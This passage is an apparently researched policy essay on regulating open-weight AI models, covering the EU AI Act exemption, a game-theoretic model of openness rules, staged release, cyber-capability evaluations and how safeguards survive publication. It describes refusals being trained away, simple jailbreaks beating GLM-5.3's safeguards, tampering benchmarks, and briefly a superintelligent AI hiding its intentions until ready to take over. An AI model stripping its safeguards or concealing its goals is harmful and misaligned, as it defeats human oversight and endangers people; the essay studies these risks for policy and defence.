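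The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI that October. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, compares this definition with the AI Act and finds that the two largely agree on what users must be free to do, but that the Act leaves out the code and the data information. The Act also does not specify what "information on model architecture" should contain. In her view, the lack of a precise definition encourages developers to make "openish" systems.

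The Commission's guidelines, published nine months after the Open Source Initiative's definition, exclude models with restrictive licences from the exemption, but not models whose developers keep data and code secret. Meta can therefore still call Llama open source in its advertising but gains no legal advantage from doing so. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, names LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct together as supposedly open models with restrictive terms. Mistral actually released its model under the permissive Apache licence but withheld the training data, and the Act doesn't penalise that.

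The Open Source Initiative's definition would make the "open source" label more accurate, but none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined would meet it. If the EU adopted the definition, the developers of those releases would have to disclose more or give up the exemption.

### A model of where to set the threshold

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice as a game. A regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, and the penalty for falling short. A developer then decides how open to make its model. Finally, a specialist, such as a company that fine-tunes the model for medicine, decides how much to improve it.

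Openness is a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the developer publishes everything and places no limits on use. The regulator's threshold is $\theta$, and a developer whose model falls below it bears a cost $p$. The model starts with performance $\alpha_0$, and the specialist raises this to $\alpha_1$. In the simple version of the game, revenue equals final performance. The developer's payoff is

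$$U_G = \big(\varepsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega) - p\,[\omega<\theta]$$

Here $\delta$ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, and $\varepsilon$ measures the reputation it gains from an open one. The next two terms are the cost of preparing a release, which rises with openness, and the cost of hosting the model, which falls as users start to run it themselves. The square bracket equals 1 if the model misses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The specialist's payoff is

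$$U_D = \big(1-\delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \frac{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}{\omega} - c\,\alpha_1\omega$$

The middle term is the cost of improving the model. It grows with the square of the improvement, and becomes prohibitive as the model approaches complete closure. The specialist does best by choosing

$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\,\big(1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\,\omega\big)}{2}$$

so greater openness usually brings a better final product. The developer anticipates this when it chooses $\omega$.

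A numerical case shows how the threshold works. Let $\alpha_0 = 1$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, with the revenue share fixed in advance. If the developer opens the model halfway, the specialist improves it to $1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 / 2 = 1.175$. The developer's half of the revenue is 0.5875. It spends 0.5 on the release and about 0.059 on hosting, which leaves about 0.029. The same calculation gives the other rows, before any penalty:

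| Openness | Final performance | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly closed ($\omega$ near 0) | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Half open ($\omega = 0.5$) | 1.175 | 0.029 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fully open ($\omega = 1$) | 1.450 | −0.275 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Without regulation, the developer keeps the model nearly closed. If the regulator sets the threshold at $\theta = 0.5$, keeping it nearly closed earns the developer $0.4 - p$, so the developer opens the model halfway once the penalty $p$ exceeds about 0.37. A smaller penalty only costs the developer money. If the regulator sets $\theta = 1$, no penalty will make the developer comply, because full openness loses money. The developer keeps the model nearly closed and pays the penalty while $p$ is below 0.4. Above that, it withdraws the model, and the specialist loses its 0.50 as well. Any threshold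 above about 0.54 has the same effect.

The paper's general formula for the switching point gives a penalty of about 0.44 here, while comparing the two payoffs directly gives 0.37. They differ because the formula uses the same final performance for the open and closed models, although the specialist improves only the open one.

In the full game, the developer and the specialist bargain over $\delta$ before the developer chooses how open to be, and for weak models this can make regulation good for both. In one example from the paper, $\alpha_0$ is 0.1, and without regulation each side earns about 0.048 from a closed model. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and earns 0.058, while the specialist earns 0.109. The bargain gives the developer 97% of any closed revenue. The specialist can sensibly accept those terms because the penalty makes the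 developer's promise to open the model credible. Without the penalty, the developer could keep the model closed and take nearly all the revenue.

Qiu and colleagues find that, for strong models, regulation can at most shift gains from the developer to the specialist. The developer of a strong model earns plenty without a specialist's help, so it has more to lose by opening the model. They conclude that regulators should adjust thresholds and penalties as models improve, and not spend money enforcing thresholds that developers will never meet.

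They also compare the theory with fifteen released models. Those with higher scores in a public ranking generally had more closed components. EleutherAI's low-scoring Pythia had none, while Google's Gemini, which scored highest, had 92% of its components closed. This fits the theory, but the models came out over several years in which the field became more capable and more secretive, so the pattern could have other causes. Chinese labs now publish models about three months behind the best closed ones. The theory can explain that only if these labs gain a lot from openness in other ways.

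The numerical case also depends heavily on the assumed cost of release. Opening the model fully costs the developer 1, as much as all the revenue the unimproved model could earn. If the cost were a tenth of that, the developer would earn 0.625 from full openness and would open the model without any regulation. A single number for openness also doesn't distinguish uploading finished weights, which is cheap, from clearing the rights to a training dataset, which can be very expensive. The game has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure that a rival's free model puts on prices.

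The most important omission is misuse. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that regulators must consider safety risks, but their payoffs include only what the developer and the specialist earn and spend, not harm to others from a model whose safeguards have been removed. In the numerical case, a rule that achieves half-openness already lowers the combined payoff from 0.90 to 0.79, so justifying it requires something the table leaves out, such as benefits to users. Harm to outsiders would make the rule harder to justify. It could also reverse the ranking of outcomes, because withdrawing a dangerous model, the worst result in the theory, might be the best one.

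In the EU, $p$ is mainly the cost of the duties that a qualifying developer escapes. A closed developer that complies with the Act pays no fine. Its only extra duties are to prepare two sets of documents and, if it is foreign, to appoint a representative. The cost of these duties is unlikely to outweigh the income from selling access to a popular model. Above the systemic-risk threshold, open and closed models carry the same duties, so $p$ falls to zero. The exemption therefore probably helps developers who would have published anyway more than it persuades others to publish.

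### Whether open models deserve special treatment

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that openness should not exempt developers from legal duties. Atkinson teaches business law at the University of Texas at Austin and was previously a lawyer at Ai2, the institute behind the fully open OLMo models and his main example. He accepts that openness helps researchers reproduce results and understand how models work, but objects that some open developers use it to excuse conduct that would be wrong in a closed company, such as infringing copyright or breaching a website's terms. He argues that giving the product away does not make this conduct lawful and can make the damage worse, because the developer passes the problem on to everyone who downloads the model.

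He also disputes the public benefits that supporters claim. In his view, open models have not broken the dominance of a few large companies, and nobody has shown that they do more good overall than closed ones. He considers one common defence circular. When people use open models to make abusive images or disinformation, supporters blame immature technology and propose more open research as the solution.

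Atkinson would allow one narrow exception for scientific research. The developer would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is research rather than making products. It would have to forbid commercial use, require others to share their versions on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers at nonprofit institutions. No release could qualify for both this exception and the AI Act's exemption, because a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model from the latter. OLMo would not qualify for Atkinson's exception because companies may use it commercially.

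Much of his case does not apply to the EU exemption, which leaves copyright and privacy law in place and keeps the two duties most relevant to his complaint. Someone who shares his concern about pirated books can still support excusing a volunteer project from appointing a representative in the EU. His argument applies more directly to the technical documentation, because if regulators need to know how developers tested their models, they need to know this for open models too.

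The best reason to keep the exemption is that documentation costs money even when a model earns none. Unlike a company selling access, a university group that gives its model away has no paying customers to spread the cost over. Open developers also often don't know who is building on their models, so a duty to inform each of those companies would be hard to meet. Kazeeva thinks the Act already does too little, and that its limited exemptions discourage people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe.

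These arguments support relief for small developers and relief from duties that publication makes redundant. They don't justify excusing a large company from recording its test results because it has published the model's weights. If cost is the concern, a developer's size and income would be a better basis for relief than its licence, since a small company with a closed model may struggle with the paperwork as much as one with an open model.

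### Antitrust protection in exchange for regular releases

Legislators can also offer leading labs something they want more than relief from paperwork, such as protection from liability under competition law. American labs have asked Congress for this protection, known as an antitrust safe harbour, so that they can work together against security threats. These include the theft of their models and attempts by Chinese companies to copy them through distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy brief from the Manhattan Institute, proposes that Congress grant the safe harbour only to labs that agree to publish models.

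To earn lighter legal duties, a lab would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. A lab that did not want to publish could decline and remain subject to ordinary competition law. A lab that accepted would have a conditional duty to open its models. It would have to release those that passed the evaluation, but could withhold the rest.

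The schedule is there because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. The brief cites this as a chief reason developers turn to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A company that builds a product on an open model wants to know that a successor is coming. The EU exemption does not guarantee one, since a developer can claim it for one model and keep the next one closed.

The proposal also targets companies that the EU exemption hardly affects. For a lab with a valuable closed model, permission to cooperate with rivals might be worth more than being spared some documentation. In the terms of Qiu and colleagues' game, the safe harbour makes staying closed less attractive, because a lab that refuses to publish loses the protection. Whether this is enough to make labs publish depends on how much they value the protection and how strong the published models must be. Labs might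 decline if Congress required models close to the frontier, but if it accepted weak ones, they could get the protection by releasing models that nobody wanted.

The two halves of the trade partly conflict. Labs want the protection partly to stop others from distilling their models, but anyone who downloads a model can generate unlimited training material from it. The labs could limit the loss by publishing versions well behind their best, which would suit the brief's aim of building an open market below the frontier.

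Cooperation among the largest labs carries its own risk because companies that meet to discuss security can also discuss prices or release timing. Congress would have to limit the protection to security work. It would also have to decide what happens to a lab whose models keep failing the evaluation. If such a lab kept its protection indefinitely, it would have a reason to prefer failure, and evaluators would have to distinguish a model that is too dangerous to publish from one that its developer has not tried to make safe.

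## How a release can be made to depend on a safety assessment

Making release depend on a safety assessment requires a test that the developer can finish before publishing the model, and an agreed consequence for each result. Some developers already run such tests voluntarily. They measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, repeat the measurements on a copy altered in the ways someone determined to misuse it might alter it, and compare the results with the capabilities of models that people can already download. They then decide whether to publish the weights, widen access in stages, limit access to certain users, or keep the model to themselves.

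Thinking Machines, the American AI company that former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has described how it went through these steps. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company released Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models that are capable but not at the frontier.

### Testing the copy a misuser would have

Thinking Machines began with its own evaluations. Some covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Others covered ordinary misuse, including harmful requests to a model using software tools. A further set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The two models performed about the same as other open-weight models on all of these evaluations.

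Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model. The four organisations found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow. Where they assessed safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

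Those results describe the model as the developer ships it. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard. It trained variants that complied with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests on them. The variants performed about as well as existing open models.

OpenAI ran a harder version of this test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, not just to comply with harmful requests. The altered model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" danger level in its own safety framework. It might have slightly extended what was possible in biology with other open models.

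Testing a compliant copy shows what a model can already do, but not what a well-funded group could train it to do. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, gives an idea of how large that difference can be. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai improved the model's coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai let the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments.

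GLM-5.3 scored considerably higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored another Chinese model, Kimi K3, at 32% and GLM-5.2 lower still. The two testers may have used different set-ups, so the size of the improvement is approximate. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have tried to improve it in the same way. An assessment that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would not have revealed this potential.

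OpenAI's approach would have come closer, though any tester has a limited budget. A published model stays in circulation for years, and people can later combine it with training methods and software the testers did not have. A careful assessor would therefore leave a margin between the measured capability and the level considered dangerous. Thinking Machines' post gives conclusions but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large the company's margin was. The company also weighed the evidence and made the decision itself, which is normal for a voluntary test but would be a weak basis for a legal condition.

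### Marginal risk and its arithmetic

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on a comparison with existing open models. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what those models already posed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for such judgements in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The assessor then gathers evidence of how much risk open models add, called the marginal risk, and estimates how easily society could defend itself against it. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time.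 For sexual images made of real people without their consent, they found the marginal risk considerable and the available defences poor. The method can therefore produce findings unfavourable to open models, and its findings can go out of date.

Let $R(S)$ be the expected harm when people have access to the set of tools $S$. The marginal risk of publishing a model $m$ is

$$\Delta(m) = R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S)$$

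$R$ depends on more than capability. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. A model no more capable than its predecessors can still add risk by being cheaper, for example if an attacker can make fifty attempts for what one used to cost.

The difficulty comes when many developers use the method in turn. Suppose a regulator allows any release with a marginal risk of at most $\tau$, and each developer compares its model with everything published so far. After $n$ releases the total increase is

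$$R(S_n) - R(S_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(m_i) \le n\tau$$

The total increase the rule allows grows with every release. If $\tau$ were three percentage points on a test of dangerous capability, and a new open model took the lead every two months, the best open model's score could rise 18 points in a year, even though each release added little and complied with the rule.

A developer that ignores the rule makes this worse, because once it publishes a model far ahead of the rest, every later developer can use that model as the baseline. For Inkling, Thinking Machines relied partly on the fact that models at least as strong in the dangerous fields could already be downloaded. That was reasonable, but this reasoning makes the standard for a careful company depend on what the least careful one has done.

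Setting $\tau$ at zero has the opposite problem. If no open model may exceed the existing ones and everyone complies, the best open model will never improve. Closed models would continue to advance, so the gap would keep widening.

A fixed level of capability avoids both results, because other companies' releases do not change it. OpenAI used one alongside the marginal comparison when it checked whether the altered gpt-oss reached its "High" level. But a fixed level can stop a company from publishing a model that adds no risk because an equally dangerous one is already public. A regulator could reasonably use the fixed level to decide when a model needs close examination, and marginal risk to decide what to do about it, with a limit on the total increase in risk over a year or two. It would have to raise or lower that limit as defences changed, since $R$ falls when people fix the flaws that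 a model can exploit.

### Tiers between open and closed

Publishing and withholding are not the only possible outcomes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that the openness of a model should depend on how well its developer has shown it to be safe. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank, and describe four levels of access:

| Level | Access | Suitable for | What the developer can still undo |
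|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | Most models | Nothing |
| Verified access | Credentialed researchers can download the weights | Frontier models above a risk threshold, with clear scientific value | New downloads only |
| Sandbox | Users experiment on the developer's systems without holding the weights | Research that does not need a copy | All access |
| Withholding | Nobody outside gets the model | Models too dangerous for any other level | Not applicable |

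Verified access is modeled on biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which admit approved researchers and hold them to security standards. It protects downloadable weights less well than it protects a service, because a single leak of the weights makes the restriction pointless. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. If releasing a model would be dangerous, a sandbox is therefore much safer than a vetted download.

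Özcan and colleagues want each decision to be based on evidence about specific threats, such as help with a chemical attack. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in the relevant field, sometimes using classified information. The developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim of safety to the supporting results. A model would become more open if its safety case still held for a wider group of users, and less open if tests showed that the model crossed a threshold.

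Companies' own decisions are not enough, because withholding a model may have little effect if a competitor applies a looser standard to a similar one. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous.

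Thinking Machines describes staged release as a way to gather evidence as well as limit harm. A developer can first let selected defenders use the hosted model, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. It can then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on its servers and give safety researchers access to the model's internals. Next it can open the hosted model to the public and watch for misuse, and only then consider publishing the weights. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage. Its reasoning is still sound, because hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of the flexibility of an open model while letting the provider monitor them and cut them off.

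People who plan serious crimes have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, so a month with little observed misuse of a hosted model is weak evidence about what they would do with a private copy. It is better evidence about careless and casual misuse.

The stages must also last long enough to be useful. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of the weights by two weeks. Security researchers who find a single flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model can find many serious flaws, but it is not enough to fix them and get everyone to install the fixes.

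Neither proposal is ready to become a legal rule. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause the process and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Measuring defenders' readiness is probably the hardest of these, because a developer can test its own model, but no single organisation knows how many hospitals or water companies have updated their software.

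### How long defenders have

The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one sets an informal limit on how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates this delay at four to seven months for hacking. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

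AISI used two kinds of test. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program for flaws, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. It also placed models in simulated company networks and measured how far they got through a multi-step attack. The attack on one network, "The Last Ones", had 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

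| Open model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Less far than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which trailed by more than seven months on the long attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model might stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking skills. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It tested only hacking, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

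AISI estimated that, in the same tests, a full-length run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with either Opus model, and might well accept a less capable model for that reason.

AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic soon put the two models in the same class for building attacks, so the lag had apparently not grown after the jump.

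Before that happened, Anthropic had given a limited group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. That is true if the restriction was meant to keep such capabilities away from attackers permanently. It did give defenders a head start of several months, although finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owners fix it.

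### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. The analysis found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but they never worked against Claude models with safeguards. The analysis concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from its abilities. It also cited CAISI, which on 17 September had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

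Anthropic's figures on safeguards show how little effort an unskilled user needs to get past them, which matters because there are many such users. But stronger refusals would not have stopped a skilled attacker, who could download the weights and train the refusals away. Z.ai's decision to publish a model with these abilities mattered more than the quality of its refusals, and a release condition that only required good refusals would have missed the main risk.

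GLM-5.3 comes close to the best closed models on some tests but not others. Z.ai's figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, put it slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming security flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but well behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). It completed 130 such attack tasks in a six-hour test, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model is therefore better at single steps than at whole campaigns, which matches AISI's findings for its predecessor.

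Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a warning about a free competitor serves its interests. Its most prominent opponent, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and he also has an interest because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they need. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei. It also quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. Her argument is about the benefits of openness and does not contradict Anthropic's measurements.

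Nathan Lambert disputed the predicted harm. In early October he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible damage. He thought a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have increased security incidents, but that society would have coped. He also noted that events could now test predictions of severe harm from current open models.

Within weeks, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his position but said he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for the expensive period of repair ahead. He gave the example of staff at the research group Epoch AI, who used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal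 would still have to get people to visit the page, and Lambert stressed that real harm requires several such steps to succeed.

The disclosures are ambiguous evidence. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are making good use of AI, since flaws can be repaired once researchers report them. But attackers can also learn from a disclosure where to look on machines whose owners have not yet installed the repair. Nobody has shown how many of October's flaws were found through open models rather than closed ones. Lambert's original claim has not failed, but two months without a catastrophe is a weak test because attackers need time to turn a new tool into a working operation.

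### Whether an uncertain harm justifies a lasting gap

Tests before release will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks argued that speculative risks are a poor reason to keep open models permanently behind closed ones. If open models stayed behind, the public would depend on a few companies for the most capable systems. That drawback is fairly certain, while the harm that restrictions are supposed to prevent may never occur.

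The evidence on hacking has weakened this objection since Brooks made it. Government and company testers have watched open models carry out large parts of an attack, and the remaining uncertainty is about how much damage real attackers will do. Uncertainty about biological weapons is still much greater. Özcan and colleagues describe two expert reviews, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own but differed widely on how urgent the danger was.

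Brooks's point about a lasting gap holds in one sense, even though defenders of precaution can reply that staged release only delays a model. If developers delay every model by six months, open models will always be six months behind, though no particular model stays closed for long. Users of open models would get every capability eventually, but later than the customers of closed companies.

How bad that is depends on the length of the delay. Open models already trail by roughly three to seven months without any legal restriction, and people who value them have found that tolerable. They would lose little if a rule kept the delay near that length and the time was used to fix software. But if the rule let no open model exceed the existing ones, they would lose a great deal, and Brooks's objection would be convincing. Longer delays should therefore require stronger evidence. A plausible threat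 is enough to justify giving defenders a few weeks of early access, but withholding a model indefinitely should require test results that tie it to a specific and severe harm.

### Whether restriction can wait for a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander expects the evidence to emerge on its own. He argues that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small version of it has happened. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

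He does not put criminal hacking there, because he expects that if open models lead to billions of dollars in damage, governments will ban them long before the internet collapses. He reasons similarly about biological terrorism. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would cause a panic and a ban. If no such disaster occurs, society will have kept the benefits of open models.

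The best counterargument to Alexander's plan, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between a small improvement and a huge one. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine further doublings. If each took four months, the interval would be three years. For his plan to work, someone would have to attempt an attack in that time, investigators would have to find that an open model had helped, and legislators would have to act. He replies that better tools would probably encourage more attempts, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

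His argument also assumes that a ban would still work after the first harm. A ban can stop new releases, but not the use of models that people have already downloaded. This may be tolerable for hacking, because software makers will use newer models to repair the flaws that an old model can find, making the old model less dangerous over time. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software repairs, so a model that gave real help with a pandemic weapon would stay dangerous for years. Waiting for a limited harm is therefore a defensible policy for hacking but a poor one for biological weapons, and a release test could set a stricter threshold for biology.

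Recognising the first harm may also be difficult. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions, which would be damage on the scale that Alexander had in mind. Lambert mentions the incident but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to new harms because it has a long history of hacks, so the incident is not clear evidence for or against open weights. The developer of a hosted model can check its logs to see whether attackers used it, but nobody keeps such logs for a private copy of an open model, so the link between model and harm that is supposed to trigger the ban may never be discovered.

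### From monitoring to action

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the advice on open-weight models that President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, while collecting evidence, assessing it against indicators of risk and preparing to act if those indicators showed danger. The NTIA, too, based its analysis on marginal risk.

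That advice was sensible when Meta had just published Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open models, and no model could build sophisticated attacks alone. Both conditions have changed. Chinese companies now publish the leading open models, and GLM-5.3 has abilities that were speculative in 2024. The gap between open and closed models has probably narrowed too. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

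President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government still does some of the monitoring that the NTIA recommended. In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release, similar to Opus 4.6's. AISI had reached the same conclusion with its short tasks. Agreement between two government institutes makes the estimate more credible, and their work gives legislators much better evidence than the NTIA had.

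The advice about acting is less developed. Congress is considering bills but has not enacted a threshold for open models, so no one is required to respond to a test result. Timing is also a problem. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out, in time to warn defenders but too late to affect the release. To inform the decision to release a model, government testers need access to it before the weights come out.

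## Whether safeguards last after the weights are published

A government that tests a model early enough could allow its publication on condition that the developer adds safeguards. That condition has force only if the safeguards still work on a copy that someone else controls. Safeguards differ a lot in this respect because they rely on different things:

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What it takes to undo |
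|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | The user choosing to run them | Nothing |
| Trained refusals | The model's habit of declining harmful requests | Dozens of training steps |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Weights adjusted so that harmful retraining works badly | Several hundred steps, in outsiders' tests |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | The model never having learned it | Thousands of steps, plus suitable material |

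Casper and colleagues, whose survey lists 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safe, accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make harmful changes require more retraining and more data.

### Filters and refusals

Anyone running a downloaded model can leave its filters off, but AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still finds them worth publishing because they prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users, and give companies ready-made filters they can use in their own products.

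Refusals are part of the weights, but refusal training mostly changes whether a model will use what it knows, and leaves the knowledge in place. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply, its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell close to zero and it became no less capable. Hundreds of versions without guardrails appeared after the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

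Refusals can also fail when nobody has tampered with the model. The technology news site TechInformed reports that government testers found the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Some developers try to protect the weights themselves. In one method, the developer simulates an attacker during training by repeatedly retraining the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt works less well. Another method, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

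Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences survive thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Researchers usually test their own defences against the attacks they had in mind, but an attacker can choose a different one.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on 21 open models, including five versions of a Llama model with added defences. It applied nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. A scoring program then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because an incompetent model is little use to a criminal even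 if it complies.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most successful of the five defended versions lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much accuracy. Retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may remove some of its safeguards without noticing.

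The defences did better against a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples, one carefully tuned defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no defence tuned this way brought the score below 0.82. Such training may therefore be worth requiring as protection against carelessness, but approving a dangerous model because of it would be a mistake. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, though in early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to alter.

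### Leaving dangerous material out

Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, after filtering out documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They also trained one model on the unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

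The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller final set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore the harmless flagged documents in the final set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

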